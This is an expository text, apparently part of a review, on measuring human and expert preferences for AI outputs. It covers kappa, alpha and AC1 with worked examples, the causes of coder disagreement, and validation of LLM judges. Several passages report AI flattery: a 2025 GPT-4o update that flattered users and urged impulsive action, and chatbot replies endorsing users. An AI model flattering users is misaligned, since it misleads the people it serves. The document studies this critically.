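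The researchers then recruited 94 American adults online. Each read one post with its three replies, in random order and without being told who or what had written them. They rated the replies almost equally helpful, giving the default 2.73 out of 4, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. Their ratings of how desirable the replies were did not clearly differ either.

These readers also looked for specific behaviours in the replies, as did two coders with clinical training from a university counselling programme. By majority vote, the readers spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both coders had marked (60%), and 86% of the instances of soothing. Where both coders found no endorsement, the readers agreed in 86% of cases. The readers had received definitions and been told to look for these behaviours, so people who are just using a chatbot probably notice even less.

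The trained coders also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation. On a similar scale, the general readers' agreement was 0.08, 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. The 60% figure is imprecise (95% interval: 42% to 75%) because it is based on only two trained coders and 30 instances.

The study shows that helpfulness ratings can miss a behaviour that may matter. It does not show that experts prefer the therapist's replies, because the trained coders recorded behaviours and did not judge which reply was better. The researchers also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone can be the right response when another person has treated them unfairly. Their general readers judged replies to a stranger's troubles, and might have felt differently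 about replies to their own.

### Whose preference should count

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between users' and experts' opinions of an update to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

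The testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for its models well, so their expertise was mainly training in the judging task. They had noticed that something was wrong but hadn't identified flattery as the problem. The episode is evidence for listening to experts, but it is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had misgivings about updates that turned out fine.

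The usual argument for favoring experts' choices over users' when the two disagree is that experts notice things users miss. This assumes that what experts notice matters for the output's purpose, and whether it does depends on the output.

An expert's choice most clearly serves the user better than the user's own choice when the output must do something that the user can't check. A tenant can tell whether a lease is easy to read, but might discover only in court that one of its clauses is invalid. The tenant wants a valid lease, so a lawyer's choice serves that goal better. The same may be true of emotional support. After a quarrel, someone may like the reply that takes their side, act on it and lose a friend. Deferring to the expert in these cases doesn't mean that the expert's wishes matter more than the user's.

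Users are better judges than experts when the purpose of the output is the user's own experience. Someone who reads a novel for pleasure and enjoys its clichés isn't making a mistake that a trained writer could correct. The legal question for Chakrabarty and colleagues was whether AI writing could take sales from human authors, and the choices of likely buyers are better evidence of that than the choices of 28 writers. Users also know things about themselves that an expert doesn't, such as how much they already understand, so an expert might choose a more complete explanation that the user can't follow.

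Expert judgements may be useful even for novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues treat their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, but these readers were paid to judge short passages they had not chosen. A phrase that seems striking in one passage may be tiresome by the tenth book. Trained readers have read more, so their choices might predict what other readers would think after longer exposure. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would take a study that follows readers over time.

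Many outputs have more than one purpose, so it makes sense to ask each group about what it can judge. For a leaflet about a medicine, a pharmacist should check the dose and patients should show whether they can follow the instructions. Averaging their preferences would be a mistake, because one group's approval could hide a wrong dose or instructions that nobody understands. *GDPval* used only graders from the relevant occupation, so its results for legal work reflect lawyers' preferences, which might differ from their clients'.

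## Measuring agreement between coders

Even carefully chosen coders may judge the same pair of outputs differently. The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which two coders make the same choice. With three or more coders, researchers usually average this share over all combinations of two coders, as *GDPval* did. In a forced choice, the average for three coders can't fall below 33% on any pair of outputs, because at least two of them must choose the same output.

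Percentage agreement is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because coders who never read the outputs would still agree some of the time. Two coders who tossed coins would agree on half the pairs on average, and two who chose the model's output 90% of the time without looking would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Many studies therefore also report a measure that corrects for chance.

### Four estimates of chance

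The common measures all have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the coders' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the furthest it could exceed chance. The result is therefore 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement. In the table below, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pairs in which the first and second coders, respectively, chose the model's output, and p is the model's share of all coders' choices combined. The formulas apply to a forced choice between two outputs.

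| Measure | Coders | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, the same number for every pair | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Close to Fleiss', with a correction for small samples |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | 2p(1 − p) |

Cohen (1960) introduced the original kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. It measures how often each of two coders chose each option, then calculates how often they would agree by chance if they chose at those rates without regard to the outputs. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 version pools all the coders' choices and uses one set of rates for everyone.

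Alpha also pools the choices, but Klaus Krippendorff built it on disagreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, which is algebraically the same form as the others. For two coders and two options,

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (a × b)

where n is the total number of judgements, d is the number of pairs on which the coders disagree, and a and b are the numbers of judgements for each option. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which Meg and Owen sort ten items into two categories. They disagree on four items, and their 20 judgements divide 14 to 6, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095. They agree on 60% of the items, which is barely better than chance.

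Alpha suits expert studies because it allows for missing judgements, and busy professionals rarely all judge every pair. Like weighted kappa, it can also give partial credit when only one coder declares a tie.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of agreement measures, wrongly describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two coders judge every item. The two measures can differ widely if the coders choose the model at different rates. Suppose one coder chooses the model in 80 of 100 pairs and the other in 40, and both choose it in 40 of the same pairs. They agree on 60 pairs. Cohen's estimate of chance agreement is 44%, because coders who lean in different directions would agree less often by luck, and kappa is 0.29. Pooling their choices raises the estimate to 52%, so both Fleiss' kappa and alpha are 0.17. If the researchers want to treat their coders as interchangeable,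 the lower figure seems fairer, since one coder chooses the model twice as often as the other.

### The same agreement with different kappas

In each of two hypothetical studies, two coders judge 100 pairs and must choose either the model's output or the reference in each pair. The coders in the balanced study choose the two equally often, while those in the lopsided study nearly always choose the model's output.

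| | Balanced study | Lopsided study |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders chose the model | 42 | 82 |
| Both chose the reference | 42 | 2 |
| Only the first coder chose the model | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second coder chose the model | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.68 | 0.12 |
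| Gwet's AC1 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

In the balanced study, each coder chose the model 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68. In the lopsided study, each coder chose the model 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

Counting disagreements makes the reason for the drop easier to see. Both studies had 16. In the balanced study, chance would have produced 50, so the coders had about two thirds fewer disagreements than expected by chance. In the lopsided study, chance would have produced 18, so they had only two fewer.

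Lopsided choices also make kappa unstable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, notes that small changes can then move kappa a long way, even below zero. In the lopsided study, the coders both chose the reference in two pairs. If they had both chosen the reference in four pairs and the model in 80, kappa would be 0.24. If they had both chosen the reference in no pairs and the model in 84, kappa would be −0.09. Percentage agreement would still be 84% in both cases.

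If one coder always chooses the same side, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is exactly 0 whatever the other coder chooses. The exception is when both coders always choose that side, which leaves kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked a model's work on social media posts, and the reported kappa was 0.000 for this reason.

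### Whether this is a defect

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118 people, and only one finds it in each of the other seven. They agree in 94.4% of cases, but the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet considers this absurd and attributes it to kappa's estimate of chance agreement, which treats every judgement as a possible guess.

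AC1 assumes that two coders agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess matches the other coder's choice half the time. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when the choices divide evenly and 0 when they all go one way. Since half of guesses match, the chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), as shown in the table. Lopsided choices therefore lower AC1's estimate of chance agreement but raise kappa's. In the lopsided study, AC1's estimate is only 18%, so AC1 is 0.80.

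Gwet also simulated raters who guessed 5% of the time and were otherwise always right, with 95% of cases belonging to one category. Cohen's kappa was 32–39% below what Gwet defined as the true value, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

The case for kappa is that coders who nearly always give the same answer may not be paying attention to what they are judging. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that people who are unsure may come to favour one label. When one label dominates, this can therefore be a sign of unreliable coding even if everyone uses that label consistently, particularly if coders disagree about the rarer labels. The lopsided study fits this description. Each coder chose the reference ten times, but they chose it for the same pair only twice, and chance alone would have produced one such match.

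AC1 can be high even when such coders agree only by chance. If two people choose the model 90% of the time without reading anything, they agree on 82% of pairs. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.78, almost as high as in the lopsided study. Gwet's simulation did not test this because its guessers chose each category half the time. Guessers in a preference study may well lean one way, for example by choosing whichever output is longer. Every case in the simulation also had a correct category, which a preference judgement doesn't have.

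Kappa's behaviour seems defensible for preference judgements, as long as readers understand what it measures. The two coders agree about which side usually wins, despite the low kappa, since each chose the model in 90% of pairs. The kappa of 0.11 correctly indicates that they hardly agree about which pairs are the exceptions, so their choices are not a reliable guide to where the model is weak.

The choice of statistic can change how reliable coders appear. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), coders chose between outputs and also answered yes-or-no questions, one of which got a "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.42 for the choices and 0.41 for that question. Agreement on the choices was 72.1%, whereas the figures for the question imply agreement of about 88%, and its AC1 was 0.846. A reader who saw only the kappas would think the coders had done equally well at both tasks, although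 the percentages alone would make the yes-or-no question seem much easier.

Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same criteria in opposite orders. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) had two AI judges score 240 answers. The judges gave the same score for medical safety 89.6% of the time and for use of evidence 80.4%, but kappa was lower for safety (0.472) than for evidence (0.721). Most of the safety scores were at a single level.

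### Percentages from different studies

Hwang and colleagues collected the agreement figures from several tests in which experts compared AI-written research reports. Their own experts agreed 55.0% of the time, compared with 68% in OpenScholar, 68.4% in DeepResearch Bench and 84% in ResearchQA. A fifth test, DeepResearchGym, reported only a Cohen's kappa, which was 0.87. Much of the range could come from differences in how the studies counted agreement, so the higher figure for ResearchQA doesn't necessarily mean that its experts were far more reliable.

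The treatment of ties alone can produce a gap of this size. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other did not. They write that giving half credit in these cases would raise their figure from 55.0% to 82.9%. But the experts disagreed on 45% of comparisons, so half credit could add at most 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. The higher figure would fit full credit, if exactly one expert declared a tie in about 28% of comparisons. Either way, the same choices can make their experts look like the least consistent in the group or nearly the most consistent, depending on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure for direct choices rose similarly, from 59% to 81%, when "no preference" stopped counting as a disagreement.

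The rule for scoring ties also changes the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who choose at random among "model", "reference" and "tie", with equal probability, would give the same answer 33% of the time. With half credit when only one coder declares a tie, they would score 56%, and with full credit they would score 78%. Agreement of 78% would therefore be well above chance if only identical answers counted, but no better than chance under the full-credit rule.

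Coders generally agree less often by chance when they have more options. If they use all the options equally often, 55% agreement with three options is equivalent to about 66% with two, since each is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 71% reported for *GDPval* isn't directly comparable with either figure because it includes half credit for ties.

A chance-corrected figure removes only some of these differences. It still depends on how lopsided the choices are and on which outputs the researchers compared. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, the same five experts, using the same rules, agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best with the worst.

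### How precise kappa is

A kappa from a small study can differ greatly from the value the same coders would reach on many more pairs. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives the usual formula for kappa's standard error, which replaced earlier ones that seemed to overstate it. For the balanced study, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.82. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many pairs. With the same proportions, the interval would be 0.48 to 0.88 for 50 pairs and 0.61 to 0.75 for 400.

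Lopsided choices also widen the interval. In the lopsided study it runs from −0.14 to 0.36, even though the study has 100 pairs and its percentage agreement is no less precise than in the balanced study.

Even these intervals can be too narrow. In Gwet's simulation with 95% of cases in one category, the formula gave an average variance of about 0.03 for samples of 20 cases, while kappa's actual variance across repeated samples was 0.15. With 100 cases, the two almost matched. A study with 20 pairs and one option strongly favoured should probably report only the counts.

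The usual confidence interval also leaves out how much kappa would change with different coders. It only estimates how much kappa would change if the same coders judged other pairs. Kim and colleagues had two evaluators make a blinded forced choice between two versions of a health chatbot on 120 questions. The evaluators agreed on 110, with a kappa of 0.810 and an interval of 0.697 to 0.923. Both worked in quality assurance at the company that built the chatbot, and neither had clinical training. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that two doctors might agree much less.

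The interval also assumes that the pairs are independent, so it would be too narrow for a study like *GDPval*, which has nine comparisons per task.

### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values using the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). Values of 0 or less are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered these divisions as a useful guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, a paper on comparing agreement between groups.

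The labels suggest more than the numbers support. On this scale, the balanced study has "substantial" agreement and the lopsided study "slight" agreement, though the coders disagreed on 16 pairs in each. The interval for the balanced study runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Other authors also use different thresholds. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the coders' scores had an alpha of 0.571, which is "moderate" to Landis and Koch but below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable.

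Using the same labels for AC1 is worse. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against it because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. In the lopsided study, a researcher could turn "slight" agreement into "substantial" agreement by switching from kappa to AC1.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, points out that how much agreement is enough depends on what the judgements are for. A kappa of 0.4 might be adequate for estimating a preference rate from 1,000 pairs, where individual errors can partly cancel out, but it would be a poor basis for telling one lawyer that a model's contract was better than theirs.

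### What to report

The full table of choices is the most useful thing a study can publish. It has only four numbers when two coders must choose between two outputs, and nine when they can also declare a tie. Kim and colleagues give enough detail to reconstruct their table. Both evaluators chose one version of the chatbot in 76 cases and the other in 34, and their ten disagreements split four to six. Readers can use these counts to calculate any of the measures above and to see whether the choices are lopsided.

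A report should give the percentage agreement alongside the table, with the rule for ties, and one chance-corrected figure with its confidence interval. Cohen's kappa is adequate for two coders. Alpha is better when there are more coders or when they judge different sets of pairs. The researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, because the same judgements can show poor agreement on kappa and excellent agreement on AC1.

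With three or more coders, researchers should also report how often each coder agreed with each of the others, because an average can hide one unusual coder. If Anna and Ben agree on 90% of pairs and each agrees with Carla on 55%, the average is 67%, the same as if every two coders agreed on 67%. Carla may have misread the instructions, or she may be the only one who noticed a legal error, and the researchers would have to read her reasons to find out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports agreement this way for AI judges, giving a kappa for every two judges as well as an overall alpha and the raw agreement.

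## What low agreement means when both outputs are plausible

A low kappa can make a study look useless. If experts can't agree on which output is better, a reader may conclude that their judgements are worthless. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The coders often chose differently on the same pair.
2. When two coders choose differently, at least one of them is wrong.
3. Judgements with many mistakes in them can't show which output is better.

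A low kappa doesn't establish the first premise. In the lopsided study described earlier, kappa was 0.11 even though the coders agreed on 84 of 100 pairs.

The second premise is that every pair has a better output, which any competent coder would choose. This is reasonable for two answers to a sum, but not for two sound business plans, one cautious and one ambitious.

A majority of coders can usually pick the better output even when two coders agree only slightly more often than chance. Suppose every pair has a better output, and each coder picks it 60% of the time. If coders make their mistakes independently, two of them agree on just 52% of pairs, but the majority of 25 picks the better output about 85% of the time. If they share a bias, such as a liking for long outputs, adding coders won't remove it.

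The argument does have some force for single pairs, where one coder's choice is poor evidence of what another would choose.

### Five causes of disagreement

Critics of a study with low agreement usually suspect that the coders were careless. A careless coder skims the outputs or clicks the wrong button, and might choose differently the next day for no reason.

Unclear instructions leave coders to guess what the researchers want. If the instructions don't mention fact-checking, one coder may look up every figure while another judges only how well the output reads.

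In a near-tie, both coders may have read carefully and understood the instructions, but the outputs give them little reason to choose one over the other.

Coders may also give different weights to the same qualities. Xu and colleagues describe two physics experts who compared explanations of how a loudspeaker can play many frequencies at once. One expert rejected an explanation that used an analogy with ocean waves, because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other chose it because the analogy was visual and easy to follow. The two experts could agree on both points and still make different choices.

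Finally, coders may interpret the user's request differently. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Which response is better depends on what the user wanted. The ambiguity here is in the user's request rather than in the researchers' instructions to the coders.

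These causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, points out that the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another.

### What makes kappa low

Imagine a large pool of coders, and let p_i be the share of them who would choose the model's output in pair i. Two coders drawn at random agree on that pair if both choose the model or both choose the reference. The probability of this is

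p_i² + (1 − p_i)² = 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i)

Let P be the average of p_i over all the pairs, and let V be its variance, the average squared distance between p_i and P. The average of p_i² is P² + V, so the average agreement over all the pairs is

1 − 2P(1 − P) + 2V

If the coders chose the model at the overall rate P whatever the pair, V would be 0 and they would agree 1 − 2P(1 − P) of the time. This is the chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa. Observed agreement exceeds it by 2V, and perfect agreement exceeds it by 2P(1 − P), so

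kappa = V / (P(1 − P))

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa this way for medical diagnoses. The denominator is the largest variance p_i can have for a given P, which occurs when the coders are unanimous on every pair. Kappa therefore measures how much support for the model varies from pair to pair, as a share of the maximum possible variance.

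Suppose 90% of coders would choose the model's output in half the pairs and 30% would in the other half. Then P is 0.6, V is 0.09, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375.

Kraemer points out that kappa can be low because the observers are poor or because there is little difference to observe. In one of her examples, a disease affects 5% of patients and a test is right 95% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, yet kappa is only 0.45. Coders would get the same kappa if the reference were better in 5% of pairs and each coder picked the better output 95% of the time, even though they would agree on more than 90% of pairs.

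*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) distinguishes agreement from reliability. Agreement is how close people's assessments are, while reliability is how well the assessments tell patients apart. Kappa behaves as a measure of reliability, so it can be low simply because the patients are very similar.

### Three ways to get a kappa of zero

The formula gives the same kappa for three very different studies.

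| Case | p_i in every pair | Chose the model | Two coders agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lead | 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Near-ties | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two camps | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Suppose 60% of coders would choose the model's output in every pair. Kappa would be 0 because that share doesn't vary between pairs, but the preference would be real. If 1,000 coders each judged a different pair, the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate would be about 57% to 63%. If the researchers also placed the outputs on random sides, coders who chose without looking would pick the model's about half the time. Something in the outputs would then have to account for the 60%, though it could be length rather than quality.

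This kappa is 0 only if the researchers record each choice as "model" or "reference". If they record "left" or "right" instead, and the model is on the left in half the pairs, then 60% of coders choose "left" in those pairs and 40% do in the rest, so kappa is 0.04. The difference is much larger for stronger preferences. If 90% of coders chose the model in every pair, kappa would be 0 with the "model" and "reference" labels and 0.64 with "left" and "right". A paper should state which labels it used.

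Low agreement can mean that coders have no preferences or that they have strong, opposite ones. If every pair is a near-tie, each coder chooses more or less at random. Suppose instead that half the coders always prefer the more detailed output, half always prefer the shorter one, and none are ever in doubt. Two coders drawn at random will share a preference half the time, so their average agreement is 50%, the same as if they had chosen at random. Kappa is 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

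*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for forced choices from anonymous coders who each judge a pair once. An even split on a pair could come from coders who all waver, from two fixed camps, or from coders who see a tie and pick at random. All three would produce the same data, so researchers need to collect a different kind of data from the coders, not more of the same choices.

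### Tests that separate the causes

One option is to show coders some of the same pairs again. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting differences between coders account for the gap between how often different coders disagree and how often one coder contradicts their own earlier choice. With near-ties, both rates are 50%, so the gap is zero. With two camps, different coders disagree 50% of the time but nobody changes their mind, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If different coders disagree on 40% of pairs and coders contradict themselves on 25%, lasting differences account for 15 percentage points.

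This calculation assumes that coders have forgotten their first choice, since remembering it would make them seem more consistent than they are. Researchers should therefore wait before repeating a pair, and swap the positions of the two outputs.

People often contradict their own earlier judgements. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten users compared pairs of responses to their own past questions, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. A change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent,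 which lowers all these figures. Each user was compared only with themselves, so differences in how people weigh a response's qualities can't explain the changes.

Having people rate the same pair twice can also suggest that a disagreement is stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. They agreed with one another less about meaning (correlation 0.445) than about form (0.688). But when they saw 24 pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form. The raters seem to have had their own steady ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although 24 repeats is a small sample.

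Showing coders the same pair twice can't distinguish carelessness from near-ties, because both lead coders to contradict themselves. Researchers can tell the two apart with control pairs, in which one output is known to be better. For example, a researcher might take a professional's budget, change the total so that it no longer matches the rows, and see whether coders choose the correct version. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such pairs right. The difference must be obvious, because the results of *JudgmentBench* suggest that even careful coders can miss subtle ones.

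Another control uses two identical outputs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included such pairs, and people gave them the top similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgements. A forced choice between identical outputs has no right answer, but a coder who nearly always picks the left one is biased towards that side.

Researchers can also ask coders how difficult each choice was or how strong their preference was. If near-ties cause the disagreement, coders should agree more as the difference in quality grows. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, two people who judged the same pair agreed only 59.1% of the time. Agreement between people and an AI judge that scored each slide was higher when the scores were further apart. It was 46.7% when the AI judge's scores were less than two points apart and 87.0% when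 they were at least ten points apart.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how coders read as they compared two responses. Coders who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often. Their rereading looks more like indecision than carelessness, since a careless coder has little reason to keep checking.

A tie option lets coders report a near-tie directly, but some use it far more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. A coder's high tie rate may depend more on how that coder uses the option than on how close the paired outputs are.

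Finally, researchers can have more coders judge the same pairs of outputs and record who chose what. If the coders are split into two camps, Anna and Ben always agree, Carla and Dev always agree, and Anna and Carla never do. If the outputs are nearly tied, any two coders agree about half the time. Researchers can also use these records to spot one unusual coder. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates, and leaving out the one who calls the most recordings abnormal raises kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. Control pairs would help to show whether such a coder is careless or more cautious.

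Removing a few bad raters won't always fix low agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistently people rated harmful content and found that consistency varied by degree, with no clear split between good and bad raters.

More coders also give a better estimate of p_i. If kappa is 0.4, the share of coders who choose the model's output has a reliability of 0.67 with three coders and 0.77 with five, according to a formula that Kraemer takes from the theory of test scores. If the true kappa is 0, the reliability stays at 0 however many coders there are, because p_i doesn't differ between pairs.

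The five causes predict different results on these tests:

| Cause | Same coder, same pair | Control pairs | Strength and ties | Several coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Choice often changes | Coder often fails | Little relation to the outputs | Some coders agree with nobody |
| Unclear instructions | Mostly stable | Coder passes if the difference counts under every interpretation | Strong preferences on both sides | Same groups across many tasks |
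| Near-ties | Choice often changes | Coder passes | Slight preferences and many ties | No lasting groups |
| Different weights | Mostly stable | Coder passes | Strong preferences on both sides | Same groups across many tasks |
| Different readings of the task | Mostly stable | Coder passes | Strong preferences on both sides | Groups change with the task |

Unclear instructions look almost the same in this table as differences in how coders weigh an output's strengths. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking coders what they thought the instructions required. If the coders were following different rules, the instructions were unclear. If they were following the same rule and agree about each output's strengths, they probably weigh those strengths differently. To find out whether coders read the task differently, researchers can have them write down what the request is asking for before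 they see the outputs.

### Experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues recruited 13 experts through the freelancing site Upwork, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field they judged. The experts compared answers to 140 questions from Reddit and took 15 to 30 minutes over each. For 75 questions, they chose between a highly voted human answer and one from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from 2022. For the other 65, they chose between two human answers, one of which had more votes. The experts made 260 judgements in total.

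| Field | Experts | Chose the model over a human | Chose the human answer with more votes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50.0% | 70.0% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80.0% | 0.65 |

The kappas range from 0.40 to 0.65, but with only 20 questions per field, they are too imprecise to show that historians agree more than economists. If two coders agree on 15 of 20 pairs and choose each side about equally often, their kappa is 0.50, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

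The experts agreed more when both answers were human, probably because those answers differed more in quality. The researchers had deliberately paired an answer that had many votes with one that had fewer. When one answer is clearly better, p_i moves away from 0.5 and V rises, so the formula for kappa predicts higher agreement. The same explanation fits the higher agreement on weaker models in *GDPval*. As models' work gets closer in quality to that of professionals, near-ties should become more common and agreement should fall, even if the coders are just as good.

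Xu and colleagues attribute disagreement to how experts weigh different qualities, and stress that it did not mean one of the experts had failed. The loudspeaker example fits this explanation well, but a few examples can't show how much of the disagreement had this cause. The researchers didn't report showing experts the same pair twice or using control pairs. They did ask whether each choice was difficult because the answers were similar in quality, so it should be possible to check how many disagreements were near-ties.

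### Sorting disagreements by cause

Zhang and colleagues tried to count the causes of disagreement in two large datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response separately, and the researchers treated the response a person scored higher as the one that person preferred. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

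The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
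| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from people's individual preferences rather than their mistakes. The table is good evidence that responses often differ in ways people could reasonably care about, but much weaker evidence about what caused the disagreements. It has no category for careless judgements, and "errors" means errors in the responses. If someone chose at random between a long and a short response, the researchers might well have filed the disagreement under length. They also excluded pairs where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference, which would have removed many near-ties.

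The researchers didn't always agree on the causes either. When three of them independently sorted 50 new disagreements from each dataset, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58.

### Testing automatic judges against one majority label

Disagreement also matters when researchers replace human judges with a language model. They usually test the model judge by collecting several human judgements of each item, taking the majority answer as correct, and counting how often the judge matches it. If ten coders split six to four in favour of the evaluated model's output on every pair, a judge that always picks that output scores 100%, while one that correctly labels every pair as divided scores zero.

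In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues study "indeterminate" rating tasks, in which some items have more than one correct answer. They propose letting people select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose Anna thinks the model's output is the only reasonable choice, while Ben thinks either choice is reasonable but picks the reference when he has to choose. A forced choice records a disagreement, although both would accept the model's output. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in indeterminate tasks, researchers can't work out from forced choices alone which answers people found reasonable, even if nobody makes mistakes.

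Guerdan and colleagues then tested five models from 2023 and 2024 as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority answer most often, so the usual method would select it. But they also measured whether each judge would make the same decisions as people about which comments to filter out, allowing for people who found more than one answer reasonable. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be 34% worse than the best judge. It made the same decision as people for 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

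The 34% depends on a guess about how many people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the dataset contained only forced choices. The gap appears if the figure is 30%. At 20% or below, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge after all. The study shows that a majority label can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. The task was to rate single comments rather than compare them, though the same problem could arise with preferences.

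Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when people agreed on a winner (73.1%) in the MultiPref preference dataset. It declared a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called a tie, so it could apparently detect some ties but not divided opinion.

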